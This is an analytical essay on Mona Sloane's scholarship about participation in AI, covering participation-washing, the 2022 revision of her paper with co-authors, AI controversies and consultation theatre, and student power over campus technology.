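# Mona Sloane on the contradictions of participation in AI

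## The participation-washing argument and its 2022 revision

Participation in artificial intelligence means involving people other than engineers, especially those who use a system or are affected by it, in designing and governing it. Interest rose sharply from about 2020. The research institute Data & Society (2023) calls this change a "participatory turn" and describes it as a move from asking experts to label data to designing datasets and models jointly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute finds the same enthusiasm in companies, nonprofits and universities, citing a workshop on participatory approaches at the International Conference on Machine Learning as one example.

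Mona Sloane, a sociologist with a doctorate from the London School of Economics, teaches data science and media studies at the University of Virginia. According to the UVA School of Data Science, she runs a lab there that studies how technology affects the organisation of social life.

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano responded to the workshop's call for "participatory" systems in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020). They warned the field against participation-washing, which means presenting weak, one-sided or exploitative involvement of people as genuine participation. That August, Sloane repeated the warning for general readers in an MIT Technology Review opinion piece, which ETV Bharat (2020) reprinted. The four published a revised version, *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane,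 Moss and colleagues, 2022), at a computing conference in October 2022. Sloane's later writing on the subject, including a 2024 commentary and a 2025 proposal for student technology councils, starts from this argument.

### Participatory design before machine learning

Participatory design is the practice of designing a technology together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Histories of the practice usually begin in Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the systems they would use on the job. According to Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) in *Power to the People*, the Scandinavian researchers wanted "workplace democracy", meaning more control for workers over wages and the allocation of tasks. One strand of the work taught unions enough about new technology to bargain over it.

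Large American companies took up participatory design in the same decades for a different reason. They brought office workers into the design of office technology because the products came out better, faster and cheaper. The workers did not necessarily benefit, and they were unlikely to gain power.

Participation had a worse record elsewhere. Development agencies used it to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and some designers turned to it when they expected the public to distrust a product. Birhane and colleagues cite an earlier example, British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. They also cite Sherry Arnstein, whose 1969 "ladder" ranked forms of citizen participation from extractive to empowering. Arnstein argued that participation that does not redistribute power lets the powerful claim they have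 considered every side while only some benefit.

AI research largely missed these earlier waves. According to Birhane and colleagues, the demand for non-experts grew when the field turned to methods that learn from large amounts of data. The builders of ImageNet, an image collection that underlies much of modern image recognition, used more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries to filter and check roughly 14 million pictures. These workers, one of the first large groups of outsiders to take part in machine learning, were paid by the task through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

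Sloane and her co-authors draw their warning about participation-washing from its history in other fields, though they don't formally define the term. They see it in development projects that manufacture local consent, companies that invite users to "co-creation" sessions to harvest product ideas, foundations that challenge the public to solve "wicked problems", and planning procedures that legitimise unjust decisions about space.

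### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues base their argument on a division of participation into three forms. One, participation as work, is the labour, often unpaid or unnoticed, by which people produce and improve AI systems. The leading example is ImageNet. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs, the dataset's makers scraped them from the web, and Mechanical Turk workers labelled them. Sloane and colleagues count the photographers, web designers and labellers as participants in every application built on the dataset. Participation as work also includes drivers whose movements feed the traffic predictions in Google Maps, and web users who classify photos for reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling humans from bots. Other examples are the unseen workers who transcribe paper receipts for apps that advertise AI, and the clinical staff who deal with a new system's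 flaws. Sloane and colleagues call this "designing for" people, where designers leave users out of the design and then rely on them to make the product work.

Participation as consultation covers short-term projects in which designers ask selected people for their views. Architects and city planners do this routinely through workshops, design sprints, hackathons or online platforms. These consultations can reveal needs specific to a place. But worries about intellectual property and cost prevent lasting partnerships, and the experts in charge often do not know how to run the sessions well or whom to invite. Some cities now require a participation workshop before they will approve a project, which gives developers a reason to hold one even if they intend to ignore what people say there.

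Participation as justice means long-term partnership with affected people. The paper groups several traditions under the phrase "designing with". Design justice puts marginalised groups at the centre of the design process and tries to dismantle the structures that disadvantage them. Crip technoscience treats disabled people as expert designers of everyday life. Participatory action research aims to give participants more control over their own lives. The paper also includes activism, citing a Brooklyn residents' association that defeated its landlord's plan for facial recognition.

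The Brooklyn case is an odd fit with the other examples because the tenants stopped a system rather than helping to design one. If that counts as participation as justice, then this form of participation includes the power to refuse, which a company could withhold from its users even in a long and friendly partnership.

### Why participation resists scale

Sloane and colleagues think that even a well-meaning company will tend to choose badly among the three forms of participation, and the economic half of their argument explains why. In business, scale means that revenue grows faster than the cost of earning it. In the technology industry, it also means that a product spreads far beyond the setting where its makers developed it. Machine learning seems well suited to this because a model learns patterns from a finite dataset, and its owner can then apply those patterns in new settings at little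 extra cost. Sloane and colleagues call this aim context-independent scalability.

They first argue that a dataset reflects where and why it was collected, and that people lose sight of this when the model is used elsewhere. The model then makes mistakes and needs more data or corrections, which users supply by answering prompts or putting up with the errors. Consultation could catch some of these problems beforehand, but it costs money each time. A company may therefore pay for it while shaping the product and stop once the product is supposed to grow without added expense. The first participants' contributions then have less influence as the product spreads to new settings.

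Suppose a firm consults residents of one city about software for screening benefit claims and then sells the software to forty more cities. Consulting residents again in each city would raise the firm's costs with every sale and remove much of the advantage of scale. If the firm skips those consultations, the other forty cities receive a tool that reflects the first city's needs, and the firm can still advertise it as participatory.

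This is a good argument about incentives, but it does not establish that participation and scale are incompatible. In the body of the paper, Sloane and her co-authors write that a product can scale and support partnerships oriented toward justice if someone budgets for the additional participation. Their conclusion that participatory design is "at odds with" scalability is stronger than that. How much stronger depends on the cost of repeated consultation, for which they give no figures.

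### The recommendations and the reCAPTCHA case

The paper makes one recommendation for each form of participation. Developers should recognise participation as work by asking users for consent, offering them a way to opt out or an alternative, and compensating those who take part. They should design each consultation for its specific context, give marginalised people room to shape the system, and document the process so that others can learn from it. Participation as justice must be genuine and long term, and it must include sharing knowledge, which is hard when the technology is proprietary. Sloane and her co-authors warn that companies can adopt the language of design justice without practising it, as happened, in their view, with "ethical AI".

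The demand for consent, opt-out and compensation is the most concrete of these, and reCAPTCHA shows how it might work. An older version of the test sometimes showed two distorted words. Google already knew the first and used it to check that the user was human. Its scanning software had failed to read the second, so Google showed that word to many people until their answers agreed, then used the result to digitise books and other material.

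Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who was shown such a prompt when she opened a Gmail account, sued Google, arguing that it was extracting free labour without disclosing it. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* (2016), federal magistrate judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the claims. On consent, Corley found that Rojas-Lozano had not alleged that she would have acted differently had she known. On payment, Corley saw no reason a consumer would expect to be paid for the few seconds it takes to type a word, particularly when they receive a free email account in return, and held that Google's profit did not amount to a loss for Rojas-Lozano. The ruling concerned consumer law and the adequacy of one complaint, but it shows how little legal support the recommendation had.

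*Dazed & Confused (2023)*, a user study of the later version with checkboxes and picture puzzles, estimates that people spent at least 819 million hours on at least 512 billion sessions, time worth at least $6.1 billion in wages. That is a little under six seconds and just over one cent per session. The estimate counts all the time people spent, including time that served only to keep bots out, so it doesn't measure what Google gained. Still, Corley and Sloane's group can both seem right, because no single user has lost anything worth suing over, but the total is large enough to matter to whoever receives it.

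Consent would be easy to arrange with a line beneath the box stating what the second word was for. Sloane and colleagues propose an alternative security check for users who opt out. Compensation is harder because billions of one-cent payments would be impractical to process. It would have to take some collective form, which they do not describe for this case.

Google has since changed the terms. In January 2026, Google employee Sheik (2026) announced in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* that from 2 April the websites that install the test would decide why and how it handles visitors' data, and Google would act on their instructions. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* now commit the company to using that data only to provide and maintain the service and keep its defences effective. That would rule out the hidden second use, transcribing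 books, and ruling it out is arguably better than asking permission for it. But visitors still help to improve the security product, and the new terms offer them neither an alternative test nor payment. One website owner replying to Sheik asked how customers could instruct Google under a contract that Google writes and they can only accept.

The last proposal in the paper is a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation, across all sectors. Each entry would link a failure to social structures such as race or class, and the database would also cover people whom designers tend to leave out, such as transgender people, and people who refuse to be counted. The idea is sensible, since published accounts of participation projects presumably lean towards success. Its weakness is the difficulty of getting entries, because the authors do not say who would run the database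 or why an organisation would report its own failure to it.

### What the 2022 version changes

The 2022 text keeps the structure, the three forms and the wording of the three recommendations almost unchanged from the preprint's August 2020 version. The argument around them changes, and some of the changes raise difficulties for the parts that stayed the same.

The most telling addition in the 2022 revision is an example about collecting images of faces. Critics had objected that image datasets contained harmful labels, lacked proper consent and underrepresented some groups. Sloane and colleagues write that Google then sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of minority groups, offering small rewards in exchange for signed consent forms. They add that people in such schemes often receive partial or deceptive information, and payment they are hardly in a position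 to refuse.

The people in the street had consented and been compensated, at least on paper, but Sloane and her co-authors regard this as another case of people with little power over the terms of their participation. Yet their recommendation keeps its 2020 wording and still asks for consent, an opt-out and compensation. The new example shows that a company could meet all three conditions and change very little, because none of them would have given these people a say in what the dataset was for.

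The 2022 text also defends a claim that the preprint mostly took for granted, that producing data should count as participation. Developers boast of how closely their systems track intimate, fine-grained data about people. Sloane and her co-authors argue that this closeness between developer, technology and subject is much the same as in participatory research, so it should also be called participation. Doing so would draw attention to unequal power and help to identify what developers owe to users.

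The preprint based participation as justice on trust, which grows from relationships of "mutual benefit, reciprocity, equity and justice". The 2022 revision replaces that sentence with the claim that designers enter long partnerships because they want to address the structural causes of harm, for example by creating mechanisms for people to seek recourse. The new wording is more demanding, since a company can have good relations with a community that has no means of redress against it. But it omits reciprocity, and a partnership aimed at the right structural problem can still leave its participants with nothing. Birhane and colleagues, writing for the same conference, list reciprocity among the attributes by which to judge any participatory project.

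The boldest new claim is that participation can be extractive in individual interactions and is "necessarily extractive at the level of ML design, development, and deployment". Read literally, this makes the third recommendation pointless, because no partnership could be genuine if extraction were built into all machine learning. The claim appears in a passage about the industry's pursuit of scale and makes better sense if it applies only to participation under those conditions, though the paper does not state that limit.

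Elsewhere they became more careful. In 2020 they wrote of the "extractive and oppressive" logics of machine learning systems in general. In 2022 they called the logics "often oppressive" and attributed them to "corporate environments". They added, without giving an example, that something similar can happen when public bodies deploy such products.

The revision also makes a smaller change to the database. In the preprint, Sloane and her co-authors hoped it would support an "ontology" of design harms, an account of what kinds of harm there are. In the later version, they asked instead for an "epistemology", an account of how people come to know about those harms. They also dropped a reference to the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's idea that organisations grow used to breaking their own rules, and asked for concrete cases in which participatory projects themselves did harm. The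 move to an epistemology suits the project, because a fixed list of harms would come from the same experts whose ways of thinking, by the authors' account, help produce those harms.

### Does unknowing data production count as participation?

Much of the argument depends on a broad meaning of "participation", which others have adopted. Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* define participation as any direct or indirect contribution to an AI system, treat all of it as labour, and cite Sloane's group on consent and compensation. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024), a study of people who broker participatory projects, likewise interprets the group's argument as a call to scrutinise every kind of inclusion, including passive and extractive ones.

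Birhane and colleagues disagree. They write that "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating" and warn against conflating participation with consultation, inclusion or labour. Two of Sloane's three forms are consultation and labour, so on this view most of her scheme describes something other than participation. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, which had an obvious interest in whether data collection creates duties to the people who supply the data. Their criterion is still worth considering, since they too document the exploitation of hidden data workers.

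The criterion divides the people who contributed to ImageNet. The Mechanical Turk workers knew they were labelling pictures for someone, but the photographers had no idea that their holiday photos were being used to train anything. People who solved the two-word reCAPTCHA fall somewhere in between, because they knew they were typing but perhaps not why.

The narrower meaning of participation seems better, given Sloane's own warning about participation-washing. If clicking through a website is participation, then a company that has harvested a billion clicks can truthfully call its product participatory. The wide definition therefore gives participation-washers their best argument. The case for consent and pay doesn't depend on that definition, because it rests on the value people create and the power they lack, and it is just as strong if their contribution is called labour. The wide definition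 does stop a developer from pointing to one pleasant workshop while ignoring the thousands of labellers behind the same model.

### Can a corporate product be just?

The other doubtful premise is that, given the logics of corporate machine learning, "it appears impossible" to design products that are genuinely just. Sloane and colleagues assert this more than they argue for it. Their material on scale shows that justice is expensive for a company, but companies do sometimes accept the expense, for instance when regulation requires it or buyers insist. Sloane and colleagues also recommend what they have just called apparently impossible. Perhaps they mean the recommendation as a standard for exposing false claims. It works well enough for that, but it gives little guidance to a developer who wants to do better.

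Birhane and colleagues are more hopeful. They want participation to "continue to grow and be refined" as a way to empower communities at the margins of society. One of their examples is Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages, in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries collected data, built translation models and evaluated the results. Participants moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas, and they produced 46 translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages. In another example, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They then refused to share the data with companies because they believed that any technology built from it should be made by Māori and benefit them first.

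These achievements count against any claim that machine learning as such must be extractive, but not against the narrower 2022 claim, because neither project was a corporate product. The Māori project kept its character by shutting companies out, and Birhane and colleagues worry that companies will profit from Masakhane's work. Their remaining case, a toolkit for documenting datasets, is closer to ordinary industry practice, and they are least enthusiastic about it. The toolkit gives participants set roles and clear tasks, with little or no room to question the larger purpose, and a better-documented dataset can still be used in a system that targets refugees.

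The two papers therefore differ more in tone than in evidence. Birhane and colleagues even set a limit that Sloane's group does not, arguing that participation convened by private actors cannot replace democratic politics, in which people hold rights and decision-makers answer to them. A proper test of the claim that corporate justice is impossible would be a commercial system whose affected users had the power to block its release, and none of the three cases involves such a system.

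## The 2024 commentary on participation, controversy and AI narratives

Sloane published *Controversies, contradiction, and "participation" in AI*, a commentary she wrote alone, in the journal Big Data & Society in 2024. According to its abstract, it examines "inherent contradictions" between participation in AI, controversy studies and AI narratives. Controversy studies is the branch of science and technology studies that examines public disputes over science and technology. AI narratives are the stories, fictional and factual, through which people picture what AI is and will do. Neither was a main subject of the 2022 paper. This account is based on the commentary's abstract, its reference list and other authors' descriptions of it.

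The 48 references cover research on participatory AI, critiques of co-design (a close relative of participatory design) and work on AI narratives. They include philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass human intelligence, and news reports about two researchers who left Google. Timnit Gebru left in 2020 amid a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Geoffrey Hinton left in 2023 and began warning publicly about the dangers of AI. The list shows which debates Sloane draws on, but not what she thinks of any of these works.

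Gobbo, Marres and colleagues cite the commentary in one sentence of *The Shape-Shifter* (2026), where they ask how public engagement can do more than inform and legitimise positions that others have already settled. The wording is theirs, not Sloane's, but Noortje Marres co-edited the collection in which the commentary appeared and presumably knows it well. If they read Sloane correctly, her concern in 2024 was close to participation-washing but covered public policy as well as product design.

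### The democratic hope in controversy studies

When experts disagree in public, outsiders can see assumptions and interests that are usually hidden in a finished technology. Scholars of controversy have hoped that such disputes would make technology more democratic by letting people without technical credentials help define the problem. Gobbo and colleagues trace this hope through several older ideas, including the "extended peer community", in which people beyond the usual experts help assess a scientific question. More recent scholars argue that a public forms only when an issue draws people in. Researchers therefore "map" controversies, using data analysis and visualisation to show who is arguing about what, so that others can join the argument.

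A dispute over British hospital data partly fulfilled this hope. In 2015 the National Health Service began working with Google's DeepMind, and a 2017 research paper by Julia Powles and Hal Hodson set off a controversy about the patient data involved. *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), a report from Shaping AI, an international project that studied a decade of disputes over AI, describes how experts who spoke for the public good dominated the argument at first. Professional bodies and the wider public then took notice, and patients became involved in the larger question of health service contracts with Silicon Valley. The dispute also strengthened regulators. But when the Information Commissioner's Office ruled in July 2017, it faulted the health service, not DeepMind.

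Shaping AI doubts that AI normally follows this course. In earlier controversies, such as the one over genetically modified food, governments took the risks that experts identified into policy, ranked them and settled on a definition of the problem. Disputes over AI have raised many problems, from racism to the exploitation of workers. The governments of Britain, France, Germany and Canada have tended to respond with flexible measures such as regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. How a risk raised in public debate becomes a priority for the regulator remains partly unresolved.

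### Doubts within the special theme

Sloane's commentary belongs to a special theme of ten articles on AI controversies, edited by Marres, Anna Jobin, Christian Katzenbach and Anders Kristian Munk. Human-IST, Jobin's institute at the University of Fribourg, summarises their introduction in *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025). The editors acknowledge that controversy can democratise technology but argue that AI's public life can also limit the possibility of participation.

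Research by Marres and her colleagues suggests that one way this happens is that experts keep control of the argument. Shaping AI's British team analysed Twitter conversations about five disputes and found participation "diverse but relatively narrow". Activists and people from the technology industry were especially prominent, and academic researchers had a notable presence. Policymakers and legal and medical professionals were prominent only in the DeepMind case.

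The team then held a workshop in London in March 2023 for about 35 specialists from government, industry, campaign groups, universities and the arts. They worked in groups, and each group assessed one dispute by cutting cardboard strips to different lengths and stacking them on a nail. One set of strips recorded who took part, on a scale from experts to the public, and others recorded features such as how many actors held power. Each group then modelled a better version of its dispute in plasticine. The groups listed experts among the participants in all five disputes, and as the only participants in the two about machine learning and large language models. They judged that few actors held power in any of the five.

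Some participants used the materials to criticise the exercise itself. At the table discussing COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, one person asked the moderator to cut a strip into many small pieces. Gobbo and colleagues interpret this as a protest at the exclusion built into participation.

The workshop participants concluded that Britain lacked the infrastructure for public participation in debates about AI. They also usefully suggested that the best time to consult the public is partway through a dispute, because the issues are highly specialised early on and the opposing sides have hardened later. But the participants were themselves experts, recruited from an earlier expert consultation. They could say that the public was missing from the COMPAS dispute, but not how a defendant with a COMPAS score would have defined the problem. Gobbo and colleagues still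 describe the method's influence on policy as potential, so the worry for which they cite Sloane also applies to their own workshop.

In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), her contribution to the theme, Lucy Suchman questions the assumption that AI is a single thing with a power to act, which people usually share even when they disagree about whether AI is dangerous. She argues that each new controversy repeats this assumption, and that the settled image of AI encourages more investment in the techniques sold under its name. Critics who don't question that image may therefore strengthen what they oppose. Suchman wants them to examine where particular techniques are used, along with their politics and effects.

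Her argument matters for participation because a citizens' panel on "AI" has to discuss court software and chatbots together, and no single body could act on its answer. A panel on one court's use of COMPAS could ask that court to stop using it. But some problems are common to many uses, and a series of panels on single uses might never reach them. Shaping AI found that British experts worried as much about how companies build AI in general, including the taking of data without consent and corporate control over research, as about any one application.

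Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026), in *A tale of two controversies*, offer some support for the local approach. They consulted experts in the same four countries between 2021 and 2023 and found two kinds of dispute. "Deep" controversies concern a particular system in a particular place, such as image recognition in a workplace. "Wide" ones, mostly about generative AI such as ChatGPT, touch many topics but have only a thin connection to each. Poletti and colleagues see the debate's move from deep to wide as a problem for democratic accountability, because deep disputes tend to involve organised communities with a demonstrable stake, while wide ones spread concern across the general public.

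Participants in the London workshop, by contrast, observed that ChatGPT was bringing many more people into a debate that experts had long dominated. Both observations can be true, because more people may now be arguing about AI while fewer of them have a specific claim on anyone who could change it.

In *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts*, Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel (2024) propose that participants should work out what the problems with AI are. People usually understand participation either as public debate that anticipates harms or as a way to improve a design by involving more stakeholders. The researchers studied a decade of French press coverage of AI, then ran an inquiry in which 25 French practitioners described AI from their own experience. These accounts produced a more varied set of problems.

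This would correct a weakness of consultation, in which the organiser has usually chosen the question before anyone arrives. But the trial was a modest test, because AI practitioners already have some influence over how AI develops. People whom a system merely sorts or scores might define its problems differently, and would find it harder to get anyone to adopt their definition.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* disputes the whole approach, including researchers' recent attempts to draw out controversies through participation. Its authors object that such work still ties legitimate participation to a well-formed critique and some degree of lay expertise. They analysed 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 YouTube videos from the French news outlet TF1.info, posted between March 2022 and May 2024. They found little sign of a public forming around AI as an issue. Commenters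 mostly attacked elites and institutions, with AI as a symbol of institutional power.

Commenters on one outlet's videos are a poor sample of the French public, and a comment box encourages complaint more than argument. Still, if the finding holds more widely, better-designed workshops would not satisfy these people, because they distrust the universities and ministries that organise the workshops.

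### Narratives and the room for public choice

AI narratives affect participation because they influence whether people think there is anything left to decide. *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024), by the editors of a special issue on generative AI, identifies four common ways of presenting the technology: hype, scandal, inevitability and silence. Some criticism of AI is also hype, because a warning that AI may end the world can exaggerate its powers as much as an advertisement does. The editors observe that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments framed months of news coverage. Scandal attracts attention but does not necessarily give the public anything to do. Silence results when journalists assume a consensus and see nothing to report.

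The idea that AI is inevitable bears most directly on participation. If AI is coming whatever people think, public engagement seems unnecessary and public opinion seems out of touch. McKelvey and colleagues say that technology firms, investors, consultancies and governments dominate this kind of talk, and that it sidelines serious discussion of harm.

They also treat product launches as a false form of participation. When OpenAI releases a new tool, millions of people can play with it, but they are adopting a future that a closed laboratory has already developed. In November 2024, testers of Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, rebelled against this arrangement by posting a link that gave the public access to the model. They accused the company of "corporate artwashing". The protest shows that testers can reject the role a company gives them, but OpenAI still controlled access to Sora,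 and the link soon stopped working.

Alarming narratives can persuade a government to act, so they are not always a barrier to participation. The Canadian case below suggests that the more important question is whose warnings the government chooses to hear.

### Government consultation as theatre

In *AI policymaking as drama*, from the same special issue, Alison Powell and Fenwick McKelvey are similarly suspicious of governments. The two policy scholars have given expert evidence in Britain and Canada. They use "consultation theatre" to describe exercises that let a government appear responsive without allowing the answers to affect policy. This resembles participation-washing by a state instead of a company, but the argument is their own. They cite Sloane's 2022 paper, not her commentary, and rather oddly use it as an example of technical discussion that sometimes left scholars like themselves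 on the margins.

Their best evidence comes from Canada. In 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told a parliamentary committee that more than 300 meetings or consultations had contributed to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Andrew Clement, a critic of technology policy, obtained the list. Most of the meetings were with industry, and they took place after the government released the bill. One of the two authors found that the list included a conversation of their own, also held after the release. These meetings could still lead to amendments, but they could not have shaped the original proposal.

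Champagne also urged the committee to read the letter calling for a pause, which Yoshua Bengio, one of Canada's best-known AI researchers, had signed. Bengio and much of the country's AI establishment then signed a second letter asking Parliament to pass the bill quickly. When Champagne introduced it, he did not mention a civil society letter that asked for changes to the bill and that one of the authors had signed. By the end of 2024, Powell and McKelvey expected the bill to die with that Parliament.

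They examine Britain's AI Safety Summit, which the prime minister convened in November 2023. Attendance was by invitation only, and the guests included many industry representatives, a handful of senior politicians and selected academics, but very few civil society groups. A research consultancy organised a parallel series of events, the AI Fringe, on subjects such as work and public accountability. They think the summit's declaration on safety may have had a negligible effect on British regulation, but they credit the Fringe with contributing to a draft bill on AI and employment rights from the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. Although drafting a bill is far easier than getting a government to adopt it, the groups left outside produced a more specific proposal than the summit did.

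Powell and McKelvey rely heavily on their own experience, and people a government has ignored have reason to think its consultation was staged. The list of Canadian meetings records who attended and when, so it does not depend on their impressions. The British evidence is weaker because a small diplomatic summit is not a public consultation and did not have to be presented as one.

They also describe JUST AI, a research project at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, as a case in which exclusion was partly temporary. In the early 2020s, the project brought artists, researchers and disabled people into discussions of AI ethics. Its work on racial justice and the environment seemed out of step with the policy debate at the time. A year after the project closed, environmental sustainability had become a recognised policy concern, but policymakers still treated racial justice mainly as a matter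 of bias in systems. The right of disabled people to refuse an AI system, which the project had also raised, remained marginal.

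## Who counts as the community, and on what terms

Proposals to make AI fairer often call for involving "the community". Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024), in *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, argued that marginalised communities should help decide what AI researchers build and what regulators allow. Shobita Parthasarathy is a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, where Jared Katzman is a doctoral student. Sloane's short reply, *Considering “Community”*, appeared that autumn in the same magazine, Issues in Science and Technology. She agreed with most of their essay but thought the word "community" needed a clearer definition.

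### The essay Sloane answers

Parthasarathy and Katzman think technical fixes come too late. Correcting a biased dataset may repair a known harm, but companies keep developing products for profit, and new inequities appear faster than anyone repairs the old ones. They want communities involved at the start, when funders, engineers and executives choose what to work on.

Their example of experts deciding alone is One Laptop per Child, an MIT Media Lab project to give internet-connected computers to children in low-income families around the world. The laptops broke often, were hard to repair and needed electricity, which was intermittent at best. Even when they worked, their content did little for local educational goals.

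Their counterexample comes from Pittsburgh. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University went to community meetings and heard from residents suffering from a nearby factory's pollution. Officials had paid the residents little attention because the residents had no data. The researchers built a system that combined residents' reports of smells with video of the smokestacks and readings of wind and air quality, and they used residents' comments to refine it. The Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to review the factory's compliance, and within a year the parent company announced that it would close the factory. The essay doesn't establish that the data caused the closure, but the residents did get officials' attention.

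Parthasarathy and Katzman also want universities to teach the social effects of technology in core engineering courses, and philanthropies to fund civic groups that can speak for communities. They want regulators to assess a product's effects on equity before it goes on sale, with voluntary, paid input from marginalised people. They concede that community-led design may be slower and harder to scale. Sloane and her 2022 co-authors expected these drawbacks to deter companies. The Pittsburgh project avoided the problem because a university ran it and had no product to sell in other cities.

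### Who, convened by whom, and how

In her reply, Sloane calls the essay "important and timely" and endorses its emphasis on universities and regulators. She objects that "community" is a fashionable word with no fixed meaning, and says anyone who uses it should specify which people they mean, who is convening them and how. She adds that the conditions under which those people take part matter.

The Pittsburgh case passes this test easily. The community was the people living near one factory, who were already meeting, and the researchers went to them. The essay's New York example does less well. The state's technology office reviewed facial recognition in schools, drew on legal cases and research, and found that even accurate systems would violate civil rights. The state then banned the technology in schools. Parthasarathy and Katzman offer this as a model of thoughtful assessment, but they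 don't describe students taking part. The ban may well have been good for students, but experts and officials made the decision on their behalf.

Sloane's questions make participation-washing easier to detect. Outsiders can check a company's claim about which people it met and who invited them, but they would struggle to contradict a claim of long partnership with "the community". Honest answers could still describe a bad arrangement. A company might say, for example, that it convened a panel of its own customers and then ignored them. Her point about conditions therefore matters at least as much as the three questions.

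Sloane is less convincing when she says that engaging with constituents comes naturally to politicians and civil servants, but not to leaders in industry or education. The Canadian government's consultations on its AI bill suggest that officials should be asked the same questions.

### Students as a test case

Sloane's example of a community is the student body. American colleges make enrolment conditional on using technology, including learning analytics, plagiarism detectors and proctoring software, which watches students during online exams. Students often don't know which systems are collecting their data and cannot refuse them.

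She developed the example in a 2025 article, *Students, Power, and Technology*, with Ella Duus, a graduate student at the University of Virginia, and Bertrall Ross, a law professor at Berkeley. They argue that digital systems have spread through campus life while students have lost influence over how universities are run.

Every university has a list of its students, so they are easier to identify than the neighbours of a factory. But the article's own evidence suggests that this list leaves out some of the people affected. Universities build profiles of applicants to estimate how interested they are and how much financial aid would attract them. Austin Peay State University permanently keeps former students' grades so that its software can recommend courses to current ones. Neither applicants nor graduates would normally vote in a student election.

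The same systems also treat some students differently from others. Sloane, Duus and Ross cite research showing that proctoring services flag people of colour and disabled people more often. At Georgia State University, a predictive program disproportionately steered students of colour towards lower-paying majors. Most students could be happy with software that works badly for a minority of their classmates, so "the student body" needs the same scrutiny that Sloane gives to "community".

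Asked who should convene students, Sloane points to educators, who can help them organise around technology and policy. But faculty have their own interests. Requests for new classroom tools often come from them, and they tend to trust the university's vetting offices to protect privacy.

In the 2025 article, Sloane and her co-authors conclude that students have usually gained a formal role after mobilising as a political group. At the University of Bologna in the thirteenth century, foreign students who lacked the legal protections of citizens formed guilds, which grew into a union with elected leaders. The union chose the teachers each year, controlled their pay and fined them for poor lectures. It could enforce these terms partly because students were capable of riot and arson. Students in the United States later gained a formal role by mobilising too.

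### Systems that students cannot refuse

The article's clearest example of forced consent is the university meal plan. Students may have to download the GrubHub app to spend the prepaid dining money in their plans, and GrubHub collects and shares data about location and behaviour for targeted advertising. A student who objects would have to give up a service they have already paid for. The article cites GrubHub's privacy policy for the data collection, but it doesn't name any university that imposes the requirement or estimate how many do.

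In other cases, universities monitored people without asking them. The University of North Carolina installed SpotterEDU sensors to track attendance without telling students or faculty. This caused mass confusion, and one dean removed a sensor. In 2022, George Washington University apologised for monitoring the locations of students, staff and faculty without their consent.

Federal law does little to prevent this. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 lets a university give identifiable student records to an outside company without consent if the company performs a service for the institution and has a "legitimate educational interest". Universities have broad discretion over what counts as such an interest. Many of the people who handle the data know the law only roughly. In a survey of 232 institutional researchers (the staff who analyse a university's own data), 53 percent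 had taught themselves about the act and 22.5 percent had received no training.

When students at Virginia Commonwealth University learned about a tool that recorded attendance through their Wi-Fi connections, more than half opted out within the two months allowed. This is good evidence that students mind such tools, though administrators often assume they don't. It is also a small success for the 2022 paper's recommendation of consent and an opt-out. But an opt-out works only for tools that students can do without, which rules out the system that delivers coursework. An opt-out also gives students no say in whether the university buys the tool.

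Sloane, Duus and Ross worry most that student data could later affect a graduate's chances of getting a job, loan, visa or insurance policy, because vendors may sell the data or use it to train AI models. The article documents extensive collection and sharing, but no case in which a graduate was refused something because of campus data. The risk is plausible but hard to investigate because the data passes through so many companies.

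### Who governs campus technology

Universities copied much of their technology governance from corporations. Boards set the general direction, committees write data policies, lawyers approve contracts, and IT offices buy and run the systems. Students rarely have a role. In a 2024 poll by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, 39 percent of institutions reported no student involvement in technology governance. Another 35 percent called student involvement "ad hoc", and only 6 percent said that students served as decision-makers.

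The article places this exclusion in a longer decline. American courts once treated colleges as standing in for parents, and in 1913 Kentucky's highest court held that a college could make any rule for its students that a parent could. That changed in 1961, when a federal appeals court ruled for black students whom Alabama State College had expelled without a hearing after they asked for service at a whites-only lunch counter. Protesters in the 1960s demanded a share in decisions, and during the 1970s students won seats and votes on governing boards. Campus activism faded after the Vietnam War. As costs and debt rose, students came to see themselves as customers, and universities came to treat them that way.

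Sloane, Duus and Ross find that 42 of the 50 states now give students some role on public university boards, and that 27 of those 42 give them a vote. They got the first figure from public websites that describe the boards. They keep the results on file and don't list the states, so readers cannot check the count. They give no separate source for the 27.

A 2022 survey they cite, by California State University and the National Association of System Heads, covered 25 state university systems. Students had a vote on 11 boards, a seat without a vote on ten, and no seat on four. They therefore had some representation on 84 percent of the boards, the same share as in the count of states (42 of 50). They had a vote on 44 percent, compared with 54 percent in the state count, though the two counts are only roughly comparable because one covers systems and the other states. Most boards with a voting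 student had only one, and boards had between seven and 25 members.

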